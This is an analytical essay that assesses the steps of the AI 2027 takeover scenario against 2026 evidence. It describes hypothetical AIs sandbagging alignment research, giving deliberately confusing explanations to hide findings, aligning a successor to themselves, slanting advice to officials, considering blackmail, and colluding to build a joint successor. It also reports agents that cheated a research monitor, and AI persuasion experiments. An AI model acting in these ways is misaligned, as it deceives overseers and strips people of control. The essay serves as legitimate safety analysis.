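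On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander had worried that companies and the press could dismiss small AI failures as ordinary bugs, whatever the AI's motives. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly did not dismiss them that way. Neither the attack nor what followed was a warning shot in his sense, which would have to frighten people about as much as the 11 September attacks did. He gives a 50% chance of such a warning shot before the point of no return.

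The first argument for the scenario is that the companies gave up little. Two weeks is about a quarter of OpenBrain's two-month lead, and OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its work. OpenBrain's safety team wanted much more. It wanted the company to stop all internal use of its best model and return to the previous one. Even that might not be enough. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but could not find realistic political assumptions that would allow a longer slowdown. In the ending they published, the company slows down and happens to succeed, but its leaders can't be sure it has.

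The evidence from the summer's incidents was also less ambiguous than the signs against Agent-4. The victim of the July attack went public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The messages could be counted, and nobody had to infer a hidden plan from odd test results to see that something had gone wrong. An engineer can also repair a faulty internet filter and check that it works. In the scenario, Agent-4 does its work and never tries to break out of its data centre.

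So 2026 is informative about whether companies act on plain evidence, but much less so about how they would treat a well-founded suspicion. It should lower the probability of this step for an AI that makes visible mistakes, and barely change it for one that schemes as carefully as Agent-4. Past incidents may still help in an ambiguous case. A safety team in 2027 could point to the Hugging Face incident if executives called its fears far-fetched, whereas OpenBrain's team has no comparable case to cite. But a company that has been through several such incidents might get used to them. The September breach came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, which at least shows that the repairs made after July did not prevent a new kind of failure.

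### Rivals and the White House

Executives' fear of losing the race is also well documented. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous models, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under a similar rule, OpenBrain's committee would have had to debate whether two months was a significant lead.

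Real leads may be smaller. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain. With that lead, OpenBrain would risk falling behind a domestic rival within weeks of stopping. Lifland expects a closer race to have mixed effects. The companies would distrust each other as well as China, but the public would probably see models nearly as capable as those inside the companies, whereas in AI 2027 it learns about Agent-4 from a leak.

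Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to address the problem in a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Outside evaluators would make it harder for a company to keep a memo like the safety team's to itself, but removing the fear of falling behind would take coordination, which no company can provide alone.

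Government could provide it, but on 26 September President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). If the officials on an Oversight Committee took the same view, the six votes would not be hard to find. Alexander nonetheless gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return, partly because he expects later administrations to be more willing. Such a pause would affect this step only if it came before the company found its Agent-4, or very soon after.

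On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor who found a system like Agent-4 could warn the board, but the accord could not compel the company to switch it off.

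## Step 3: the AI aligns its successor to itself

When the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, Agent-5 is only about a month from replacing it as OpenBrain's best model. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the Spec. If training achieved that, people would have a loyal AI far more capable than the disloyal Agent-4, whose plans would then fail. The race ending therefore requires successor alignment, in which an AI builds the next AI to serve the builder's goals.

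### What Agent-4 does

OpenBrain has already assigned Agent-4 the research for Agent-5, so Agent-4 doesn't need to break into anything. According to the AI Futures Project, Agent-4 does most of its alignment research properly, because most of that research doesn't threaten it. It sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on the small part that might solve the alignment problem or expose its scheming, and on capability research that would lead to its replacement.

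At the start, the AI knows as little as humans do about how goals form inside a network, and it has the same few makeshift ways of changing them. Its advantage is labour. After the vote, its 300,000 copies work at about 60 times human speed, so in a month each copy does five years of thinking and together they do 1.5 million researcher-years. But OpenBrain doesn't have enough computing power to run experiments for that many researchers, so algorithmic progress speeds up much less.

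Agent-4 therefore chooses mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts inside a network compute, which needs a lot of thought and relatively little computing power. The field also suits Agent-4 because people have trouble following it. Agent-4 experiments on tiny networks and uses what it learns to write cleaner programs that do the same jobs. It then finds out which of its techniques still work on large networks and applies those to itself. By November it understands its own circuits well enough to rewrite much of them as long but readable code, and the result is Agent-5.

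Agent-4 also has to decide what goals to give Agent-5. Training has left Agent-4 with many conflicting drives, and it can't tell which are its real goals and which are urges it would rather lose. It postpones the question by giving Agent-5 one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. This means gathering power and removing threats so that the Agent-4 collective can grow in whatever way it turns out to want.

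With this shortcut, Agent-4 doesn't have to write down its values, but human developers could try the same thing by building an AI whose one goal is to keep people safe and leave the big decisions to people. If that were enough, OpenBrain could have done it with Agent-4, so the shortcut can't explain why Agent-4 succeeds where the company failed.

### Why it might be easier for an AI

On AXRP, Filan objected that if alignment is very hard for people, it is probably very hard for AIs too. Lifland agreed that the two difficulties are probably related. He recalled that Agent-4 holds back capability research partly to give itself more time for alignment, though it can't hold back much. He then gave several reasons why an AI might still succeed.

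He was most confident about the amount of effort. Adjusting for quality, he guessed that Agent-4 puts at least 1,000 times as much thought into aligning its successor as the human researchers could. This argument is good if more thinking solves the problem, but weaker if progress depends on slow experiments or on philosophical questions that have no agreed answer for a trainer to reward. Scott Alexander mentions the second possibility on Astral Codex Ten as a reason AI might learn to automate the economy before it learns to solve alignment.

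Lifland also suggested that an AI may only have to pass on the goals it already has. Training has produced those goals once and might do so again, whereas people are trying to instill goals that training hasn't yet produced. Filan added that networks of the same kind might tend to end up with the same goals. But that tendency may not carry over to Agent-5, which has a very different design from Agent-4 and which the AI Futures Project calls arguably a new paradigm.

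Another idea was that training pushes any capable AI towards wanting power and survival, in which case Agent-4 would hardly have to do anything to align Agent-5. Filan pointed out that Agent-5 would then want power for itself. It might well begin by getting rid of Agent-4. Lifland accepted that the idea couldn't explain what happens in the scenario.

Lifland also mentioned an argument he had heard from others. A person who enhanced their own mind gradually could check at each stage that their values had survived, and an AI that changed itself gradually could do the same. He wasn't sure this applied to Agent-4. It may apply more than he suggested, since Agent-5 comes partly from Agent-4 untangling its own circuits.

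Agent-4 has to give the right goals to a system much more capable than itself. In AI research, one copy of Agent-5 is twice as far beyond the best human genius as that genius is beyond a typical OpenBrain scientist. Agent-4 can't rely on watching Agent-5's behavior, because OpenBrain tried that with Agent-4 and it failed. It has to read Agent-5's goals directly from the network. So an AI that starts with no special insight into its own mind must make a scientific breakthrough that humans have not managed, within about two months.

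### Doing the research while hiding it

Agent-4 also has to keep the breakthrough to itself, because people who understood the method could use it to align Agent-5, or Agent-4, to themselves. Alexander thinks this makes the AI's position much harder. An AI that only wanted to prevent alignment could do bad work and call the problem difficult, but one that wants a loyal successor has to do excellent alignment research while giving people convincing false results. He thinks developers could plausibly catch this with lie detectors, probes and better oversight.

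Developers could also play AIs off against each other. Alexander imagines them telling an AI that if it hands over the real research, they will make sure the future includes some copies of it, and that if it refuses, other AIs will probably get what they want and it will get nothing. The offer depends on whether the developers can keep their word and recognise real research.

Weaker AIs flag some of Agent-4's lies. When people ask for an explanation, Agent-4 claims that the work is too complicated for them and makes its answers needlessly confusing. It gets away with this largely because the company ignores the alignment team's memos, so steps 2 and 3 should be somewhat correlated. If the committee had voted 6–4 the other way, it would probably also have demanded clear explanations.

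Lifland has conceded part of Alexander's point. He commented on Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, which replied to a critique by Vitalik Buterin. Lifland wrote that the AIs would have to stop people from discovering how the AIs themselves check alignment. He thought a superintelligence could probably manage this, but that it could be a significant constraint for AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, especially if they had solved interpretability and had to hide it for a long time.

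That time is short in the scenario, where OpenBrain has a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027 and superintelligence in December. Lifland's median of two years to get from automated coder to superintelligence leaves room for a much longer wait after Agent-4. An AI that had to hide its best discovery for a year, from colleagues who were using AI to check its work, would be far more likely to be caught than one that had to hide it for a few weeks. A slower takeoff therefore makes step 3 considerably less likely.

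In the same discussion, the researcher Tom Davidson proposed a way to catch an AI that withholds research. Developers would ask both the AI and human experts to list the 50 most promising lines of work. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, which the developers could train against. Davidson was writing about defensive technology, but he compared withholding it to sabotaging alignment research. Kokotajlo replied that leaders who trust their AI wouldn't bother with the test, and that a few suspicious employees couldn't build enough agreement to get it done. Davidson also doubted that OpenBrain would make the effort. The test works only if the experts can recognise the important idea, which is easier for vaccines or air filters than for a field that only Agent-4 understands.

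### Whether Agent-4 would want a successor

An AI with its own goals has the same reason people do to fear a more capable AI that doesn't share those goals. Gatlen, who published a long response to the scenario, argues that Agent-4 would hesitate to make itself obsolete without solid assurance that Agent-5 would share its goals. It might write code only a little better than Agent-3's while it worked on alignment for as long as possible. It might also let a predictable flaw into Agent-5, report it, and propose a line of alignment research as the easy fix. A misaligned Agent-4 could then seem more concerned about safety than anyone else at the company.

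Gatlen gives a 7.4% chance that Agent-4 could align Agent-5 sufficiently in one month, and a 21.3% chance that Agent-4 would think it had. If Agent-4 always recognises success, it is wrong in about two-thirds of the cases where it thinks it has succeeded. If it doesn't think it has succeeded, Gatlen puts the chance of a delay of three months or more at 58.2%. Multiplying this by the 78.7% chance that it doesn't think so gives a chance of about 46% that Agent-4 doubts its success and delays that long. Gatlen describes these numbers as intuitions, so the decimal places mean little, but few other estimates for this step have been published.

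A three-month delay would use up OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. Gatlen expects such outside pressure to force Agent-4 to build its successor eventually, whether or not alignment is ready. Agent-4 would also have to compare a flawed Agent-5 with alternatives such as a successor that OpenBrain designs without its help. So the objection is a good reason to doubt the scenario's dates, but a weaker reason to think Agent-4 would never build Agent-5.

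Copies of Agent-4 might also disagree. They share the same weights and so start with the same drives, but those drives conflict, and copies doing different jobs could weigh them differently. A single copy has no wish to survive, which removes one reason to join a conspiracy. One honest copy could tell the humans about the plan. In a study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, however, teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did, which gives some reason to doubt that a copy would speak up. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents also stayed out of the July attack on Hugging Face, yet OpenAI was slow to realise that its other agents were responsible.

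If Agent-4 concluded that it couldn't align a successor, it might try to escape. Lifland called this the strongest case for escaping, because an AI that expects to lose either way has little reason to stay. Otherwise, staying is better because the leading companies own most of the world's advanced chips, so an escaped AI would probably fall behind the AIs still inside those companies. Each new copy of the escaped AI would also be another chance for someone to notice it, and an escape attempt would give people the clear evidence that the safety team lacked in step 2.

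Even if step 3 fails, people may not be safe, because Agent-4 could make a mistake and produce an Agent-5 that serves neither Agent-4 nor people. Suppose, for illustration, that step 3 has a 40% chance of happening as written, and that half of the failures still produce an Agent-5 that works against people. The chance of a hostile Agent-5 would then be 40% plus half of 60%, or 70%. An estimate of the race ending exactly as written should use the 40%, while an estimate of takeover in general should use the 70%.

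### AI researchers in 2026

AIs now do some of this work. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed human researchers at finding better ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Each copy had its own workspace, and they shared a forum.

A larger study followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and power-seeking, in small open models. Teams of five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared their results for up to 48 hours. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

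share closed = (score − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score)

A model that starts at 40% on an honesty test and closes 85% of the gap to a perfect score ends at 91%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each problem and gave a method credit only if it improved the results on all of them.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85%, according to Anthropic, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed an average of 20%. Across the whole study, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to suggest methods, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems the humans tried. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas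 after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

The last experiment is the most relevant to Agent-4. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 to align. This was a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and got the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best set had only about 2,400 examples.

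This supports the scenario because it shows a weaker AI changing a stronger one's behaviour quickly and with little effort. If a few thousand examples are enough, an AI with other aims might not need to do anything conspicuous. Anthropic also says it might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly, which is the arrangement Agent-4 exploits.

This evidence doesn't extend to Agent-4. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were very close in ability, and the score came from an automated audit in which one AI invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and grades the response. In the scenario, Agent-4 passes tests of that kind while keeping its own goals. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how the scenario's AIs lose their good character in step 1. They also warn that some failures may appear only over days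 of work, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

A monitor also found that the agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of those eight methods reached the top three for its problem. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. Agent-4 reasons in strings of numbers, so a monitor like this one could read little of what it was thinking.

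Alexander points out that companies could run millions of copies of an AI no smarter than the best human researchers, and that this might be enough to solve alignment before any AI is capable of taking over. Good automated researchers in 2026 make that more plausible, so the same results lower the probability of step 1. But if an AI like Agent-4 does arise and stays in use, its skill at research makes it more likely to succeed at step 3.

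How easily people could catch an AI aligning its successor to itself depends on how much of the work they still do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the company's bottleneck. In the scenario, OpenBrain has handed code review to Agent-3. Anthropic still had people reviewing code in 2026, but a company racing a rival would be under pressure to speed up the slowest part of its work.

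## Step 4: government comes to depend on the AI

In November 2027 Agent-5 works only inside OpenBrain. It can't direct factories and weapons until people outside the company give it authority, and in the race ending they do so willingly. Officials find its advice useful and keep asking for more, without ever making one big decision to hand over power.

### From the company to the Cabinet

OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5, which share one memory and can read the company's emails and internal messages, so they know what evidence would lead the Oversight Committee to trust them or stop them. The AI Futures Project doesn't think the committee would be hard to persuade, since it has already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind. OpenBrain still has its older models monitor everything, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete,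 Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system.

Agent-5 then shows the committee what it could do with more freedom. It could run power plants and data centres better, develop very profitable products and lobby the government for OpenBrain. It could also help the military with weapons research and launch untraceable cyberattacks on China. The committee grants it more autonomy in all these areas.

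In December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. It appears on video calls as a charismatic avatar and works like the best employee they have ever had, but a hundred times faster. Separate copies on extra-secure computers handle classified material. Within a few months it advises most senior officials, and losing it would feel to them like losing their laptop and their best friend on the same day.

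Agent-5 uses this position carefully, slanting its advice and trading favours. For example, it might tell one politician that a certain senator would support their plans in return for help with hers. It mostly obeys the rules, and would blackmail a stubborn official only if it were extremely sure it wouldn't be caught. It could probably attempt an open coup, but prefers not to because people could probably still switch it off if they tried.

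When the AI Futures Project calls December 2027 probably the last month of plausible human control, it is mainly forecasting what officials would choose, since they could still physically shut the AI down. Someone who thinks officials might change their minds in the spring of 2028 has reason to put the point of no return later. By the middle of 2028 in the scenario, officials still have to approve Agent-5's major decisions but almost always do, and military commanders have overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of decisions on weapons.

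### Persuasion and dependence

The AI Futures Project suspects that a superintelligence might be able to talk anyone into anything, but leaves this out of the story. Agent-5 uses ordinary office politics and lobbying, and the project maintains that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at them as a typical corporate lobbyist.

The claim is plausible if Agent-5's political skills are ordinary but its other skills are not, because it is also the best analyst, engineer and weapons designer available to the people it lobbies. A typical lobbyist's skills alone don't seem to be enough, since Washington has plenty of typical lobbyists and none of them controls the government.

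The AI captures the government through persuasion and dependence. Officials come to believe what the AI wants them to believe, and they can't do their jobs as well without it, whatever they believe about it. One way to compare the two mechanisms is to imagine the story without each in turn.

The government's dependence on the AI seems to matter more than the AI's charm. If a very charming AI gave mediocre advice, a sceptical president could cancel it and the government would work much as before. It would be much harder to cancel an AI that designed better weapons than any human team, even if it had no charm. The race with China makes this dependence much stronger, because a president who cancelled the AI while China had its own would face a rival's superintelligence without one.

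On AXRP, Lifland also attributes this dependence mostly to AI's usefulness. He expects government to adopt AI somewhat later than companies, but he expects officials near the top of the executive branch to feel pressure to use it once they see other people getting far more done with it. Inside the company, he thinks AIs might be making basically all the strategic decisions within months, because they would obviously make better ones than people could.

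Dependence alone doesn't give a supplier control, however. A defence ministry depends on its electricity company, but the company can't use that to set defence policy. An adviser is different because it can slant its advice without anyone noticing. Rejecting some of the advice does little to protect officials unless they can tell which advice is slanted. If an AI slants 20 of 1,000 recommendations in its own favour, and officials reject 5% of the 1,000 without knowing which are slanted, they will on average accept 19 of the 20.

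A good track record can make this worse. Earlier in the scenario, OpenBrain's staff are sceptical about letting Agent-3 influence company strategy, but relax as it does well on short-term decisions. Officials can check whether a forecast for next month came true, but not easily whether a five-year plan for the arms industry serves the country or the AI that wrote it, so the trust the AI earned on short-term forecasts carries over to its long-term plans.

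Persuasion still matters when somebody raises a doubt. In the scenario, a few people notice that Agent-5 seems to play down arguments against whatever suits it, but their evidence is circumstantial. Others dismiss them, partly because earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes hadn't come true. Even suspicious people often soften after long conversations with Agent-5, so experiments on AI persuasion are relevant here.

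### AI against debating champions

The most thorough of these experiments come from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on a British policy question. They then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, without being told which, and rated the position again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of a control group, which had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

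The human persuaders had strong incentives, and the best of them could win £1,000. One group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 tournament entrants. Another was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Points moved, against control | AI's lead in points |
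|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their average effect rose to 9.7 points, though the improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI's average.

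The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it sent about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater sent 54 words after a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

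A fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

### From one conversation to a state

The result supports part of the AI Futures Project's premise. The premise assumes only a typical lobbyist's skill, and AIs of 2025 and 2026 already beat professional persuaders in text. The canvassers and debaters also failed to keep up, which suggests that a determined official could not simply learn to argue back.

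But the participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy with a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that politicians, negotiators or people the audience already trusts might be more persuasive than the humans they tested. A defence secretary has staff who disagree with each other, a public record to defend and career reasons to say no. People who already knew more about an issue were also somewhat harder for the AI to win over. Its lead fell from 7.0 points among the less informed to 5.4 among the better informed. Cabinet members should know much more about their subjects than either group.

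The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the participants again, mostly about ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked about the charity got a new £1 to divide, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how they divided it.

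So a single conversation would not give anyone control of a government. In the scenario, officials talk to Agent-5 for hours every day, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would add up, keep the first effect from fading, or make people tired of the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future work. The AI's advantage is still some reason for concern, because it comes from making more plausible claims than the reader has time to check. Busy ministers already receive claims like that every day, and one who relied on an AI for briefings would get them all from a single source.

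The experiments provide even less evidence about dependence, because participants lost nothing by ignoring their partner. A better test of step 4 would be to give people an AI that improves their work for months, then have it slant a few recommendations and count how many they catch.

### Why a government might not go along

Governments buy things slowly, and the scenario allows for this. In late 2026 the American defence department starts expanding its contracts with OpenBrain, and bureaucracy delays the work. But slow procurement is a weak objection to Agent-5 becoming an adviser in December 2027, because officials need only a video call to consult it and the armed forces don't have to replace any equipment. It is a much stronger objection to the next stage, in which the military builds Agent-5 into its weapons and command systems within months. Officials would have to be worried enough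 about China to speed up or bypass rules that usually take years to get through.

Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* finds it extremely unrealistic that the committee would be "jubilant" about a chance to beat China decisively. It argues that great powers care about strategic stability, so the prospect that one side might be able to disarm the other would terrify everyone involved. The reviewer finds the scenario less frightening because its bad outcome depends on leaders acting irresponsibly.

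The reviewer's criticism of the committee's mood is fair, but officials don't have to be reckless to become dependent on the AI. A frightened president would want better intelligence about Chinese weapons and better ideas for a treaty, and Agent-5 would be the best source of both. In the scenario, the AIs propose a treaty and use it to get rid of their remaining rivals. The reviewer also concedes that responsible and irresponsible action can look very similar from a distance.

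The reviewer's comments on secrecy may be more damaging. Companies have to sell their models to pay for research, so officials and foreign governments would probably get to know advanced AI gradually instead of meeting Agent-5 as a surprise. They would have time to see how earlier models go wrong, but also more time to get used to relying on them. This habit already exists to some extent. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reported in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that many politicians, civil servants and others in similar positions whom he knew were comfortable consulting several AIs about decisions. He meant this as good news, because several AIs can check one another.

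Lifland suspected that government trust would tend to concentrate on one supplier, though he wasn't sure how strong the effect would be. A company that officials favoured could use their help to crush its competitors, and a capable AI could lobby for that favour. Filan had suggested to him that if three companies had equally good AIs, each might get a third of the government's attention. If Lifland is right, the habit of consulting several AIs might not last.

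The American government also divides power on purpose, so an AI that had won over the White House would still face Congress, the courts, the states and the military. These bodies restrain each other partly because they get their information from different people. In the scenario, the leaders of Congress, the cabinet and the military all consult copies of the same AI, which knows what each of them wants. This weakens those restraints without any change in the law. Courts and state governments play almost no part in the scenario, but a lawsuit or a governor's refusal to allow a special economic zone could delay Agent-5, though it could probably wait.

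Public hostility is an obstacle only if voters can act on it. In the scenario, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain in July 2027 and 60% disapprove, yet the government keeps supporting the company because it fears China more. The United States has no national election between November 2026 and November 2028, and in that time Agent-4 appears and Agent-5 wins over Washington. By the time people vote, Agent-5 has made life comfortable for people who lost their jobs and made politicians generous. If the AI arrives a year or more later, as the team's current forecasts suggest, the 2028 campaign could take place before Agent-5 wins over Washington and give an angry public a chance to stop it.

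AI can also enter politics through campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for controls inside AI companies, so it would do little about these uses or about officials who came to rely too heavily on an AI.

### Tools to resist persuasion

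Buterin's main objection to the scenario is that the leading AI gains enormous powers, in persuasion as well as weapons, while everyone else stays roughly as capable as before. He argues that people shouldn't have to face a superintelligent persuader alone when they could have help from a slightly less intelligent AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. Simple versions already exist, such as a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for false rumours and suspicious links. He also thinks the splitting of the internet into smaller communities helps, because it prevents any single source from reaching everyone.

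He admits that getting such a tool to everyone in the scenario's short time would be very difficult. But if a few people make all the important decisions within a single election cycle, only they need it. Equipping thousands of politicians, officials and company programmers is a far smaller job than equipping the public.

Kokotajlo replied that nobody would have built the tools in time. In his scenario, nobody is technically able to build them until 2028, and by then OpenBrain and its AIs might be working to undermine anyone who tried. No rival company has a trustworthy AI that is nearly as good. DeepCent's might be good enough, but it is also misaligned, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese AI anyway. In the same discussion Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that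 chatbots sometimes encourage. Developers obviously needed that defence and still didn't have it ready.

The reply is convincing about an analyst that can match Agent-5 in argument, but simpler checks are possible. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract the factual claims from every persuader's message and check them on the web, which is more than their participants managed. An official could use something similar today. It would catch false statements, but an adviser as good as Agent-5 could still mislead people by choosing which true statements to mention.

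In the scenario, weaker AIs also correctly warn about Agent-4, but OpenBrain ignores them. This suggests that the shortage of tools matters less than the other reason Kokotajlo gives, which is that American leaders decided in late 2027 that OpenBrain's AIs were aligned and have seen only confirming evidence since. A military buildup that didn't rely on that judgement would also slow them down against China.

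Kokotajlo doubted that a few suspicious employees could build enough agreement to test their AI. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, objected that he thought OpenBrain's employees could achieve a lot if everyone there wanted protection against the AI. Kokotajlo agreed, but said he was imagining leaders who trusted the AI.

Whether leaders would question their AI at step 4 depends heavily on step 2. Leaders who were willing to do so would probably have stopped using Agent-4 in October, so most cases that reach step 4 involve leaders who weren't. They would explain away a tool that contradicts Agent-5, as they did earlier warnings. Doubts about how real presidents would behave should therefore lower the probability of step 2 a good deal and that of step 4 much less. Slow military procurement or an election at the right moment could still delay the government's dependence on an AI, even when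 leaders trust it completely.

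## Step 5: no comparable AI takes the human side

By the middle of 2028 American officials approve almost everything Agent-5 recommends, and they can't tell when its advice is slanted. If a company had built an AI that was loyal to people and nearly as capable as Agent-5, that AI could read Agent-5's research, test its claims and tell the president what it found. The race ending therefore requires every AI close to Agent-5 in ability to be misaligned too, or not to intervene.

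This premise is easy to miss because the story has so few AIs in it. The AI Futures Project invented a leading company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and imagined the others three to nine months behind. After the summer of 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals almost disappear from the story.

### How OpenBrain stays ahead

In August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent has 10%. American companies together have 70%, so OpenBrain's domestic rivals hold about half of the world's total, but the AIs they release in July only approach the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January. The rivals ask the government to slow OpenBrain down, but the president is already on OpenBrain's side.

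OpenBrain's lead grows because each company's AIs do its research, and OpenBrain's AIs speed it up more. In August, they make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 25 times faster than it would be without them, while DeepCent's AIs make its progress 10 times faster. At those speeds, DeepCent would need two and a half months to make the progress OpenBrain makes in one. DeepCent's research would speed up as its models improved, so the lead grows more slowly than this, from two months in September to three in November.

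The White House also has a contingency plan to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. It is unclear in the race ending whether this happens. In the July 2025 discussion of Vitalik Buterin's critique, Kokotajlo said he imagines that during 2028 the leading AIs and their companies absorb their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business. Step 5 therefore rests partly on a consolidation that the published story leaves out, and a loyal AI at a smaller company would have to disappear during it.

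### The bargain between the two AIs

DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, but it recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. It could tell Beijing, but Beijing would probably then look for the same behaviour in DeepCent-2, so a misaligned AI has a good reason to keep quiet.

The two AIs have different goals and no reason to trust each other, so they need an agreement that neither can break. The AI Futures Project suggests that they could design a new AI whose purpose is to carry out the agreement, then replace both originals with it while each side watches the other. If one side cheated when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight all of its rival's infrastructure and the 30% of its own that already ran the new AI. Hiding a few data centres would be dangerous too, because the new AI would hunt for them once it ran on most of the country's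 chips.

Consensus-1 is such an AI, and the public treaty gives the two AIs an excuse to build it. Once it replaces them both, no rival AI remains that could later side with humans.

The method depends on skills that nobody has today. Both AIs must be able to give a successor exactly the goals they agreed on, which is the same problem as in step 3, except that the other AI may be cheating. DeepCent-2 must also check a design that a more capable AI helped write. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) nonetheless thinks superintelligences in this position could probably design a successor that splits the resources fairly. He gives this view, which is his own rather than the institute's, in MIRI's April 2025 commentary *Thoughts on AI 2027*.

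DeepCent was three months behind in November, yet DeepCent-2 is worth bargaining with and gets a share, partly because it has influence over China's army and factories. An AI equally far behind but loyal to its makers would have had the same leverage and could have used it for people. So even by the scenario's own account, a lag of a few months doesn't make an AI irrelevant.

### How far behind a friendly AI could be

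Buterin argued that if the strongest AI could turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors and air filters in the same time. Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly superintelligence could prepare for any particular attack, but he doubted that one would exist close enough in capability to the strongest AI. With AI improving as fast as it does in the scenario, he thought a six-month lead was probably too big for the defenders to overcome, because the stronger AI might find a strategy they hadn't thought of or sabotage their preparations.

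Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even while AIs were rapidly improving themselves. But at least one of those companies would need an aligned AI. Aligning an AI takes time and computing power that a company could have used to make it more capable, which is known as the alignment tax. He expected this tax to set a company back by more than three months.

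Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed fine, because spreading physical infrastructure widely enough for a takeover would take years. Their disagreement fits into one condition. A friendly AI arrives in time if

company's existing lag + alignment tax < longest lag at which defence still works

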